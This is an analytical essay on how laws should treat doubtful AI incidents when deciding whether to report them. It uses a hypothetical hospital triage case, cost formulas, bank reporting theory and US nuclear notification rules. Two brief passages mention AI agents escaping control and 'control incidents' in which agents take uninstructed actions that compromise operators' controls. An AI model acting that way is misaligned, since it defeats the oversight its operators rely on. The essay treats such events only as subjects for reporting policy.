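# Default rules for resolving doubt about reporting AI incidents to regulators

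## Reporting duties and the doubts they leave open

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong with a product, a plant or a service. Such duties are common in industries where failures can kill. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives American examples: hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration, and manufacturers must report malfunctioning medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration. More recently, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53 of 2025 have required some AI companies to report certain events, and New York has followed California.

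An incident, broadly, is an event that caused harm or broke a safety limit. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Each law sets its own reporting threshold, which usually depends on how bad the event was, what caused it and how sure the company is. The organisation that makes or runs the system normally has the duty to report, since it tends to learn of a failure first. It reports to a regulator for the sector or to a general office. Deadlines are shorter for more serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) summarises the AI Act's deadlines as 15 days in the ordinary case, ten after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

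A first report can alert the regulator that other users of the same product may be in danger, or that officials may need to step in that day. As reports accumulate over months and years, investigators can look for patterns in them. A report can also lead to an enforcement case that ends in an order or a fine.

Learning and enforcement conflict, because people do not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can punish them. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found few that try to do both. The FAA avoided the problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its confidential reporting scheme for aviation workers. Enforcement does seem to change behaviour, though. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under state laws that made firms report data breaches to the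 attorney general, possibly because the duty deterred careless security.

### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

A legal duty generally covers severe, completed harm. Voluntary channels take in much of the rest, such as near misses, hazards that nobody has yet run into, and worries of individual employees or members of the public. Both are narrower than what NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes as information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

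Voluntary reporting systems depend on goodwill, which does not transfer easily between industries. The FAA scheme has collected more than two million reports since 1975. When the American rail regulator copied it, again with NASA in charge, 23 of about 800 railway companies took part.

Mandatory and voluntary reporting can operate together. In October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies published guidance for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask these organisations to meet any legal reporting duties that apply to them and also to voluntarily share details of agents that escaped control or nearly did.

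Someone who reports an AI incident voluntarily can send the report despite doubts and state them in it. Under mandatory reporting rules, a company has to decide whether the rules require a report, and it may have to answer to the regulator later if it decides wrongly.

### Five kinds of doubt in one case

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department uses a triage model, software that reads each arriving patient's admission notes and vital signs and assigns one of five levels of urgency. One evening the model assigns a feverish, slightly confused 71-year-old woman to level four, which means she can wait two hours. After ninety minutes a nurse notices a problem with her breathing, overrides the model and moves her to level two. By then an infection has reached her blood, and she spends nine days in intensive care. The hospital bought the triage model from a software company, which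 had built it on another company's language model.

The hospital must first find out whether the event happened as it seems. Perhaps the clerk typed 36.9 instead of 39.6, or the nurse's screen showed an out-of-date ranking. With an ordinary scoring formula, staff could enter the same values again and get the same score. A language model's output usually has some randomness, so the same notes might give level four on one run and level three on the next, and the supplier may have updated the model in the meantime. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised this difficulty for AI systems in general, saying that incidents are hard to reproduce because outputs can differ under similar conditions. Logs help where they exist, but monitoring misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative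 AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Suppose the logs confirm the level-four ranking. Did it cause the harm? The patient was already ill when she arrived, and doctors may never know whether ninety minutes made the difference. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has done much of the groundwork on AI incidents, has a reporting form with a field for exactly this question. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, list six ways in which an AI system can be linked to an incident. All six could fit the triage case:

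| Link between system and incident | What it would mean in the triage case |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | The model misread the notes and gave a wrong ranking |
| Contributing factor | The department was short of staff, and the low ranking lengthened the wait |
| Failure to act | The model should have flagged signs of infection and did not |
| Overreliance or intentional misuse | The nurse trusted the ranking and did not look at the patient |
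| Human error | The developer used flawed training data, the hospital configured the model badly, or the clerk mistyped a temperature |
| Failure to comply with the law | The model worked as intended but used her records unlawfully |

Several rows can be true at once, and the person filling in the form may tick more than one. The rows also involve different parties, none of whom can see the whole chain. The software company can see rankings from all its customers but perhaps not what happened to the patients. The hospital knows what happened to its own patients but nothing about other hospitals, and the firm behind the language model may know neither the rankings nor the outcomes. For some AI harms, the causal question may have no answer for a single event. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten incidents through an eight-criterion test of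 whether an event warrants international attention. The test worked for sudden, severe events with a traceable chain of causes. For psychological harm from chatbots and for mass-produced sexual deepfakes, they could not tell from a single interaction whether the harm would have occurred without the AI.

Even when the facts and the cause are settled, the hospital may not know whether the event meets the legal definition. More evidence about the patient won't help, because the uncertainty is about the definition's wording. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts as an AI incident any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The triage case fits easily if the ranking played any part in the harm. If the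 nurse had caught the error within minutes, the OECD term would be "hazard". The same near miss would still be an incident under the draft international standard that Garris presents in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, since that definition includes events that "can result in harm". The American guidance of October 2026 covers a "control incident", in which, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A triage model that did its assigned job badly would fall outside that definition, however sick the patient became. The AI laws add narrower terms, "serious incident" in the EU and "critical safety incident" in California, and neither law defines plain "incident".

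Whether the event was serious enough to report is a separate question. Nine days in intensive care sounds serious, but the answer would be less clear if she had spent one night under observation. Perset and Aranda call the assessment of seriousness "highly context-dependent" and leave it to each jurisdiction. Gomez and colleagues object that a phrase like the AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health" presupposes a measurable threshold that developers do not have.

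AI makes severity harder to judge because the harm can be statistical. Suppose the triage model ranks one patient in 200 too low. A department that sees 60,000 people a year would then keep 300 of them waiting too long. Most would recover, and none of the 300 cases need look unusual on its own, but a regulator would plainly want to know about the total. The OECD's definitions allow for this, since a "series of events" can count and small incidents can add up to a serious one, but a rule that assesses each event separately would not capture that total. Gomez and colleagues give the real case of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak was generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. They thought each image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, and all of them together four or five. They also report that the deepfake case did not reach level four in any single category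 of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptors. The high score for the total therefore seems to rest more on their judgement than on the scale. That judgement looks right to most people, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could cite the descriptors.

Finally, the hospital may not know which authority or law applies. A triage model may be a medical device, which would give the device regulator jurisdiction. The body that oversees hospitals, an AI authority and, if the model drew on another patient's file, the data protection office may have jurisdiction too. If somebody had tampered with the model, the event would fall into a different category. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, propose separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems do through misuse or malfunction, and NIST plans separate guidance for each. The hospital and the software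 company may also each assume that the other will report. General-purpose AI makes such overlaps routine, because the same model can be used in a clinic, a bank and a school. One remedy is a single place to report. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of chemical spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency.

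### Why AI incidents are hard to define

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident, despite the OECD's efforts. According to its page *Name it to tame it*, the organisation's experts and government delegates deliberated for more than 18 months and drew on a survey of over 30 existing frameworks and laws. Their definition is broad enough to include hate speech, copyright violations and damage to a company's reputation. That breadth suits the OECD's own monitor, which collects incidents from news reports. If the same definition triggered a legal duty to report within 15 days, it would cover a very large number of events, and legislators have mostly chosen narrower definitions.

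Narrowing raises its own difficulties. Reactors and aircraft come with written operating limits, so a breach can often be read off an instrument. Few AI systems have an equivalent, and the American agencies' advice that operators define the permitted scope of each agent's actions is in effect an attempt to create one. The questions Sidhu and colleagues list as open include whether harm that never materialised should count, when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In the triage case, the incident might have ended when the nurse stepped in, when the patient went home, or when the software company corrected the model for every customer.

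The reporting forms have the same problems. Only seven of the 29 fields in the OECD's form are compulsory, but two of those, the incident's severity and the system's link to it, are among the hardest things to know early on. Both fields let the person reporting choose "other" and explain, but neither offers "not yet known". The international standard has a target date of October 2027 and, according to Garris, it will not cover the criteria for when to report, who must report or to whom.

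### Three defaults

The company therefore has to make the first decision while the doubt remains, and it has its own reasons to find that no duty applies. Wei and Heim describe how some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A regime can leave uncertain cases to the company's discretion or set a default for them.

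One default is to report when in doubt. Under this rule, the hospital would send a provisional report the next morning, giving the ranking, the times and the patient's condition and marking the cause as unknown. It would complete the report later, or retract it if the model turned out to have played no part. The regulator hears early, but also has to read about many events that turn out not to be AI incidents.

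The opposite default is not to report until the company has established that the event qualifies. This keeps the number of reports low, but it also rewards companies for not investigating. For example, a hospital that never examines the logs never establishes that an event qualifies, so it never has to report.

The third default is to investigate first, within a time limit. The hospital might have 15 days to pull the logs, question the nurse and ask the software company whether other customers have seen the same error. This works best for doubts about what happened and what caused it. It does little for doubts about the legal definition or the competent authority, which a phone call to the regulator might settle in an afternoon, and it does nothing to protect patients at other hospitals that are running the same faulty model in the meantime. If the hospital still cannot tell on the fifteenth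 day whether the ranking harmed the patient, one of the other two defaults has to apply, and the law needs to specify which.

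## When an uncertain event is worth reporting

Whether a doubtful event is worth reporting depends on the chance that it matters, the harm that a report could prevent and the burden of reporting. An event matters if a regulator who heard of it could prevent further harm. In the triage case, the model might have a fault that makes it rank feverish patients too low at other hospitals too, and the supplier might fix the fault once told about it.

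Let p be the chance that the event matters, H the harm that a report averts if it does, and c the cost of writing, sending and reading the report. A report averts p × H on average, so society gains from it when

*p × H > c*, which is the same as *p > c / H*.

If, to use invented figures, a useful report averts $1,000,000 of harm (H) and each report costs $5,000 (c), the break-even probability is 0.5%. At that probability, 200 reports cost $1,000,000 and, on average, one of them averts $1,000,000 of harm. A report with a 99% chance of being useless is still worth sending, because it costs $5,000 and averts $10,000 of harm on average. This is the basic case for a report-if-in-doubt rule. A duty that applied only to events that more likely than not matter would start at 50%, a hundred times the break-even point.

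H is the harm a report would prevent, not the severity of the event. A patient's death adds nothing to H if the supplier has already withdrawn the model, because a report would prevent no further deaths. A near miss can have a high H if 200 other emergency departments run the same software.

### The company's own threshold

The company does a different sum, because most of H falls on strangers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) made this point about AI incidents early on: the organisation that shares an incident bears the costs, such as bad publicity, while the benefits go to everyone who learns from it. A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of disclosure, D, with the fine it risks by keeping quiet. If F is the fine and q the chance that the regulator discovers an unreported event that mattered, silence costs p × q × F on average. The company reports when

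*p × q × F > D*, which is the same as *p > D / (q × F)*.

Suppose a company faces a $1,000,000 fine for failing to report an incident, a 20% chance of getting caught and a disclosure cost of $50,000. Its expected fine for not reporting is $200,000, so it reports an event only if the chance that the event is reportable exceeds 50,000 / 200,000, or 25%. It therefore doesn't report events with a chance between 0.5% and 25%, even though they are worth reporting. Real companies also employ people who care about patients, which should lower the threshold somewhat.

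Society's sum leaves out F and most of D, because a fine moves money from the company to the state and customers who leave mostly buy from a competitor. For the company these losses are real, and bad publicity is only one of them. Fear of exposing intellectual property can also lead to under-reporting, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which cites the gap in verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, also cites fear of lawsuits. It reports that in cyber insurance, companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and suppress forensic findings that could serve as evidence of negligence.

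Liability also affects how much the company finds out. With the same invented figures, staying silent about an event that has a 10% chance of mattering costs the company $20,000 on average. If it investigated and reported only a confirmed problem, it would expect to pay $5,000 (10% of $50,000) plus the cost of the investigation, so investigating would save money if it cost less than $15,000. But if disclosing a confirmed fault also brought lawsuits costing $400,000, disclosure would cost $450,000, more than the $200,000 the company expects to pay for hiding the fault. The company would then stay silent whatever it found, so it would have no reason to pay for an investigation.

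### Moving the company's threshold

Lawmakers can change each of the three numbers in the company's formula. All the figures here are invented:

| Change | Calculation | The company reports above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 / (20% × 1,000,000) | 25% |
| Fine rises to $5,000,000 | 50,000 / (20% × 5,000,000) | 5% |
| Chance of getting caught rises to 50% | 50,000 / (50% × 1,000,000) | 10% |
| Protection cuts the cost of disclosure to $10,000 | 10,000 / (20% × 1,000,000) | 5% |
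| All three | 10,000 / (50% × 5,000,000) | 0.4% |

On these figures, better detection alone cannot close the gap, since a company certain to be caught would still report only when the probability was above 5%. Closing the gap with the fine alone would require raising it to $50,000,000. The three changes together push the company's threshold slightly below society's 0.5%, and the company begins to send reports that are not worth their cost.

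A report-if-in-doubt rule works differently, because it changes what the company can be fined for. Without the rule, the company pays only if it kept quiet about an event that mattered. With the rule, silence about a doubtful event is a violation even if the event came to nothing. Let r be the chance that the regulator discovers an unreported event that proved harmless. The company now reports when

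*[p × q + (1 − p) × r] × F > D*.

With the original invented figures and r at 2%, the threshold falls from 25% to about 17%. At 4% it falls to about 6%, and at 5% the company reports every doubtful event. Harmless events have no victims and attract no press coverage, so r will stay near zero unless inspectors read the logs of those events. The rule has some effect even without inspections. Under a "reasonable belief" standard, a company that gets caught can argue that it did not believe the event was reportable. If that argument succeeded half the time, the effective chance of a fine would be 10% and the threshold 50%. The rule would remove that argument and bring the threshold back to 25%.

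Protection for the reporter lowers D. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggests that a neutral third party collect incident details under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the company's identity. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes that Article 73, the AI Act's reporting duty for providers, borrow from European aviation law, which combines compulsory reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of names. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more cautious. It expects reporting systems to work better when companies share an interest in reporting a risk, or when the law adds safe harbours or other incentives. The formula can include a shared interest as a gain to the company. If reporting an event that mattered gained the company $300,000, for example because other companies' reports in return helped it fix the fault, its threshold would be 50,000 / (200,000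 + 300,000), or 10%.

Regulators can also offer lower fines to companies that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found two advantages: the authority doesn't have to spend resources detecting people who report themselves, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. This works well when the company knows what it did. In the invented case, a company that is certain the event mattered expects to lose $200,000 by keeping quiet, so reporting would still be cheaper with any fine below $150,000. If the chance that the event mattered is only 10%, the expected cost of silence is $20,000, which is less than the $50,000 cost of disclosure, so even waiving the fine entirely would not persuade the company to report. Doubtful events need a lower disclosure cost, or a penalty for silence that applies to them too.

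### When reports crowd each other out

The analysis so far has assumed that someone acts on every report, but regulators have limited staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 uncertain events happen in a year, 50 of them matter, and the regulator can investigate 80. Under a strict rule, companies report 80 events, of which 30 matter, and the regulator investigates them all and finds those 30. Under a broad rule, companies report 500 events, of which 48 matter. If the regulator picks 80 reports at random, it finds about 8 of the 48. If it can sort the reports well enough that the 80 it investigates include 80% of the 48, it finds about 38.

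| | Reports | Reports that matter | Important events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Broad rule, random selection | 500 | 48 | about 8 |
| Broad rule, good sorting | 500 | 48 | about 38 |

Of the 420 extra reports, 18 (about 4%) matter. This average is well above the 0.5% break-even point, but a regulator that selects reports at random still finds fewer important events than before. The formula *p × H > c* left out competition between reports for investigators' time. Once every investigator is busy, an extra report can displace a better one, so *c* has to include the value of the investigation that does not happen.

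Suppose the strict rule has filled all 80 places, with 30 of the reports describing important events, and one more report arrives that has probability p of describing another. A regulator that picks 80 of the 81 reports at random now finds (30 + p) × 80/81 important events on average. This exceeds 30 only if p is above 37.5%, the share of important events among the first 80 reports. Under random selection, then, an extra report helps only if it is more likely than the average report to describe an important event. Under perfect sorting, it does no harm beyond the time it takes to read.

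Real regulators fall somewhere between random selection and perfect sorting. In this example, the strict rule does better if sorting places fewer than 62.5% of the 48 important reports among the 80 that the regulator investigates. Assuming random selection also undervalues reports that aren't investigated, since officials can search them later when a pattern appears.

The 500 reports include the 80 that companies would have sent under the strict rule. If each company marked those 80, the regulator could investigate them first and again find 30 important events. A broad rule does damage only if the regulator doesn't learn which events the companies consider serious.

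### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

An economist studying banks worked out how that loss happens. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, examined the duty of banks to report suspicious transactions to the government. His result was that heavier fines for silence can make the reports less informative. The full derivation is in the working-paper version, Takáts (2006), which builds on five assumptions:

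- The bank cannot put everything it knows into a short report.
- The government fines the bank only for failing to report a transaction that it later prosecutes, and never for reporting an innocent one.
- The bank is never certain, so any transaction might be money laundering.
- The bank has two jobs, monitoring all transactions and reporting the suspicious ones, and both cost money.
- Nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew at the time.

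In the model, the bank may pay to examine a transaction, which gives it evidence that raises or lowers the probability of laundering. It then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, not the evidence, and chooses how hard to investigate with or without a report. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of transactions are laundering and that the bank's evidence points the right way 90% of the time. A transaction that looks suspicious then has a 32% chance of being laundering, and one that looks innocent has a 0.6% chance.

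With a very low fine, the bank does not monitor its transactions and the government learns nothing. With a moderate fine, the bank monitors them and reports only those that seem suspicious. A reported transaction then has a 32% chance of being laundering and an unreported one a 0.6% chance, so the government knows where to investigate. With a very high fine, even a 0.6% chance is too risky for the bank, so it reports everything. Each reported transaction then has a 5% chance of being laundering, which the government already knew. If the government uncovers 80% of the laundering among suspicious transactions under the moderate fine, it prosecutes about 72% of all laundering, compared with 12.5% under the very low or very high fine. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. Society is worse off under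 the very high fine than with no fine, because the bank spends money on monitoring and reporting to no purpose.

If filing a report costs very little compared with monitoring, there may be no moderate fine that works, because any fine high enough to make the bank monitor transactions is also high enough to make it report all of them. The example has a useful range of fines, from about $37,000 to about $1.2 million for each missed case, because it uses invented costs of $10 to monitor each transaction and $100 to file a report on it.

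Takáts would therefore lower the fines, or give banks with a good reporting record a safe harbour, a period in which they cannot be fined for a missed report. He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report, because each report makes the others less useful, which the bank has no reason to consider. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee would discourage careless reports without making banking more expensive. He also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder, which already raises the bank's risk of getting caught.

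Takáts found that American bank reports rose while prosecutions fell after 1999, which is consistent with the model. But those figures are national totals, and in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections of Italian banks did not only increase low-quality reports.

The model needs changes before it applies to AI companies. An AI company mostly reports itself, whereas a bank reports its customers. Takáts cites an estimate that a bank report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours, but an AI company may lose far more by disclosing a fault in its own product. AI companies therefore probably start from under-reporting, as in the 25% example. They can also send more than a yes or a no, because a provisional report can include logs and the company's own estimate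 of p, which an inspector can later compare with the logs. Both differences weaken assumptions on which the crying-wolf result depends.

A developer with strong legal protection and large fines for silence could still over-report, as the banks did. The last row of the first table, with its threshold of 0.4%, describes that situation. Takáts thinks the problem extends well beyond banking. He mentions product warnings, where companies that fear lawsuits list every conceivable hazard and customers stop reading.

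### Defaults that push companies to disclose

Economists tend to approach this problem by asking how large the fine should be, while lawyers have asked who should lose when nobody has spoken. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that a court filling a gap in a contract can choose a rule that the better-informed party dislikes, rather than the one most parties would have wanted. The better-informed party then has to reveal what it knows to escape the rule. Lawyers call such a rule an information-forcing or penalty default. Suppose a carrier is liable only for the ordinary cost of a late parcel unless the sender has declared a higher one. A sender whose factory will stand idle without the parcel then has a reason to say so.

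*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006) applies the idea to regulation, using five examples from American environmental law. One is California's Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed chemicals unless they can show that the exposure is low enough. If the science is unclear, the business has to warn or pay for better science.

A report-if-in-doubt rule can work the same way. The triage software company would have to report the event unless it could show by the fifteenth day that its model played no part. The company holds the logs and the rankings from all its customers, so it can often settle the question more easily than anyone else. It could no longer avoid reporting by declining to investigate.

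The argument depends on the company being better informed, which is not true for some of the triage doubts. If the question is whether "serious" covers one night under observation, the regulator knows its own interpretation better than the hospital does. The same reasoning would put the burden on the regulator, for example by treating an unanswered question from the hospital as permission not to report. And if doctors can never know whether ninety minutes made the difference, no default can reveal the answer, so the rule only determines who bears the consequences of the doubt.

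Information-forcing defaults also fail when disclosure costs more than the default does. A sender who declares a valuable parcel may have to pay more for carriage, and might prefer to risk sending it undeclared. Likewise, an AI company would accept an expected fine of $200,000 if disclosure would cost it $450,000. A default therefore needs either enough protection for those who disclose or a large enough penalty for those who don't to make disclosure the less expensive choice.

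### What nobody can yet estimate for AI

Lawmakers choose F, and a regulator could measure most of c within a few months by timing the people who write and read reports. The other quantities are harder to measure.

Nobody knows p, the share of uncertain AI events that matter, because measuring it would require following up events that companies did not report. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) conclude in *Deviant Machines* that the number of undetected AI incidents is unknown and that the disclosed counts they examined are all undercounts. H is uncertain too, since it depends on how many other users run the same model and on whether the regulator can act in time. It might be enormous for the worst events that people fear from AI. With an invented H of $1 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.0005%, which is too small for anyone to judge from a single event.

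The chance of getting caught, q, depends on how often outsiders notice failures that a company keeps quiet about, and no one has a list of the failures they missed. D varies between companies, and only the company itself has much idea of its size. The case for the broad rule also depends on how accurately a regulator could sort AI reports, and no AI reporting regime has run long enough to show that.

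Some of this ignorance matters less than it seems. The company's threshold divided by society's is

*(D × H) / (q × F × c)*,

which comes to 50 on the original invented figures. The ratio does not contain p, so lawmakers can judge whether companies are likely to under-report without knowing how many uncertain events matter. If H were only $100,000, a tenth of the original figure, the company's threshold would still be five times too high. Whether a broad rule would swamp the regulator is a different matter, since the answer does depend on p and on how well the regulator can sort.

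## Nuclear power: notify early, withdraw later

American nuclear power plants have worked under a report-if-in-doubt policy since 1983. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, requires them to report certain events by telephone within hours, including some whose importance is not yet known. If an event turns out not to have been reportable, the company that holds the plant's operating licence can withdraw the report with another call.

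### Calls within hours, a written report within 60 days

According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, the agency first required licensees to report by telephone in 1980, giving them one hour to report any of 12 types of significant event. In 1983, partly because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it revised the list and added its system of written reports to the regulations. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) reduced the reporting of events with little or no safety significance.

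The telephone duty is section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 50.72. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, from the government's online edition of the code, gives the text in force on 9 July 2026. It has three deadlines:

| Deadline | Main events |
|---|---|
| One hour | The licensee declares an emergency, or departs from the plant's technical specifications to deal with one |
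| Four hours | The technical specifications force a shutdown; the protection system trips a running reactor; emergency cooling water enters the reactor; the licensee plans a news release or tells another agency about a safety matter |
| Eight hours | The plant or its main safety barriers are seriously degraded; the plant is in an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety; a fault could have stopped a safety system from working; a contaminated person goes to an outside hospital |

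Technical specifications are the operating limits in a plant's licence.

The eight-hour group includes some near misses. The NRC's 2013 manual *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (NUREG-1022) gives the example of a standby pump that seizes during a test because it contains the wrong lubricant. Staff then find the same lubricant in the backup pump. The backup never failed, because nobody had tried to run it, but the licensee must still report that the system could have failed.

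Under section 50.73, a written report is due within 60 days after discovery (eCFR, *Licensee event report system*), but some calls never lead to one. In another of the manual's examples, a battery charger failed at full power and staff could not repair it within the two hours that the technical specifications allowed. They began to shut the reactor down, so the licensee had to call the NRC, which learned of the problem while it was still unresolved. Staff fixed the charger when power had fallen only to 96%, and because they never completed the shutdown, the shutdown criterion did not require a written report.

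After the first call, the licensee must report at once if the plant's condition gets worse, and must pass on the results of later assessments. It must also report any plant behaviour that its staff do not understand, whereas the OECD's AI incident form has no box for "not yet known".

Defects in safety equipment fall under a separate duty, 10 CFR Part 21, which applies to suppliers as well as licensees. A company that finds a deviation in a safety part has 60 days to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If the evaluation is unfinished by then, the company must send an interim report that describes the deviation and gives a completion date. A plain investigate-first rule doesn't specify what to do when the investigation is still unfinished. A supplier that lacks the means to evaluate the deviation must tell its customers within five working days so that they can evaluate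 it. Under a similar rule, the company that supplies the triage model would have to warn its hospitals if it couldn't judge the effect of a faulty ranking itself.

### Doubt, judgement and discovery

The manual addresses doubt in its discussion of unanalysed conditions, which are plant states that the safety studies did not cover. If a licensee is applying engineering judgement and doubts whether to report, "the Commission's policy is that licensees should make the report". This policy, which comes from the notice that accompanied the 1983 rule, has limits. For example, a licensee need not report small pockets of gas in a cooling system if earlier analysis has shown them to be harmless.

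The advice encourages reporting but is not binding, because only laws, regulations, licences and orders create legal duties, according to a notice in the manual. A licensee that does not report a doubtful event therefore breaks no rule if the event turns out not to have been reportable. If it was reportable, the licensee has violated section 50.72 and can hardly use its doubt as an excuse. In terms of the break-even formulas, the policy removes that excuse without adding a fine for silence about harmless events.

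Under the NRC manual, engineering judgement can be a documented analysis or a qualified person's opinion, depending on how complex and serious the matter is. The NRC suggests, but does not require, that licensees record who made the judgement, when and why. The standard for reporting a fault that could have disabled a safety system is a "reasonable expectation" that the system would have failed. In one case, inspectors found damaged bearings in a standby diesel generator, and the second generator had similar damage. Neither had broken down, but the licensee had to report because there was reasonable doubt that the generators would have completed a long run.

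The 60-day clock for the written report starts at discovery, which is generally when a technician first sees a problem, even if an engineer only looks at it days later. Some problems need an evaluation before anyone can tell whether they are reportable. Under the 2013 manual, the licensee can take time for that, in proportion to the safety significance, but should act, and if necessary report, once "significant doubts begin to arise".

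A company might try to avoid a duty to report by never reaching a conclusion. The NRC anticipated this in a related regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, which gives licensees two working days to report information with significant implications for public safety. The notice for that rule warns that a licensee "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant". The NRC can infer what the licensee thought from what it did, such as the effort it put into an evaluation. This works less well if a company never looked at the problem, because it leaves no such evidence.

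### One notification and its retraction

The manual describes a notification that an unnamed plant made and later retracted. The reactor was in cold shutdown, and staff were testing its fuel by "sipping", which detects radioactive material leaking from fuel assemblies. They found four confirmed leaks and 12 possible ones. Staff had tested the 12 only once, but a large part of one batch seemed to have failed, so the licensee called the NRC and asked the fuel's manufacturer for help.

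Further tests showed that the 12 suspicious readings came from radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel, and that no more assemblies had failed. The licensee concluded that the fuel cladding, the metal tube that encloses the fuel, was not seriously degraded, and that the event had therefore not been reportable. It talked to the NRC's regional office and retracted the notification. The NRC considered the retraction appropriate.

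To retract a notification, a licensee calls the same operations centre and explains its reasons. There is no deadline, but the NRC expects the call soon after the engineering review ends. If the original call followed a finding that equipment was inoperable, the licensee must explain why it now believes the equipment could have worked all along. The manual includes an example of a retraction with inadequate reasons, so the procedure is more than a formality.

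The NRC keeps a retracted notification in its database together with the retraction. This makes licensees less tempted to retract notifications to clean up a plant's record, and it lets officials consult the notification if a similar false alarm occurs elsewhere. But a licensee can cancel a written report by letter, and the NRC then deletes it from the database.

### Why calling costs so little

Notifying the NRC takes little time. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* gives an official estimate of 563 notifications a year, or about three every two days, taking 281.5 hours in total, or half an hour each. Reactors account for only some of this, because the estimate covers every kind of NRC licensee, including users of radioactive materials. It presumably leaves out the engineering review that may follow a call, which can take far longer.

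An NRC duty officer is available 24 hours a day to take calls, as the agency's 1980 rule, *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, already provided. The officer asks about the plant's condition and what might happen next, then alerts senior staff if necessary. Reports are easier to sort this way than in writing because the officer can question the caller immediately.

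The technical specifications settle many cases before any doubt arises. For example, some reactors have accumulators, tanks of boron-treated water that supply emergency cooling. If the boron concentration in one tank is outside its limits, the plant has 72 hours to correct it and another six to reach a shutdown condition. Under this criterion, the licensee must send a written report only if the tank was outside its limits for more than those 78 hours, so nobody has to judge whether it would have worked in an accident.

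The NRC can also replace judgement with a threshold later. Its *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii)*, a 2014 supplement, endorsed action levels for losses of emergency-preparedness equipment written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Earlier advice had left much about such losses to engineering judgement.

Officials can also observe events directly, because resident inspectors work at the plants. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires licensees to give inspectors office space and immediate access. An inspector may therefore discover an event that the licensee chose not to report, even a harmless one, so staying silent is riskier than it would be for a company that officials never visit. Some licensees have assumed that mentioning an event to the inspector was enough, but according to the manual they must still call the operations centre.

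A report made in doubt at one plant can be useful at others with similar equipment, and the NRC uses the reports to look for faults that several plants might share. Reporting also brings publicity, but the harm to the licensee is probably modest. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #2*, the NRC posts new notifications on its website every working morning, with an archive going back to 1999, so one more is unlikely to attract much attention.

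### The industry's objection

The industry nevertheless thinks it makes too many calls. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute petitioned the NRC to drop immediate notification for all non-emergency events. The NRC invited comments in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Non-Emergency Events* (2018) and received 16 submissions, according to Doyle's *Status of PRM-50-116* (2019).

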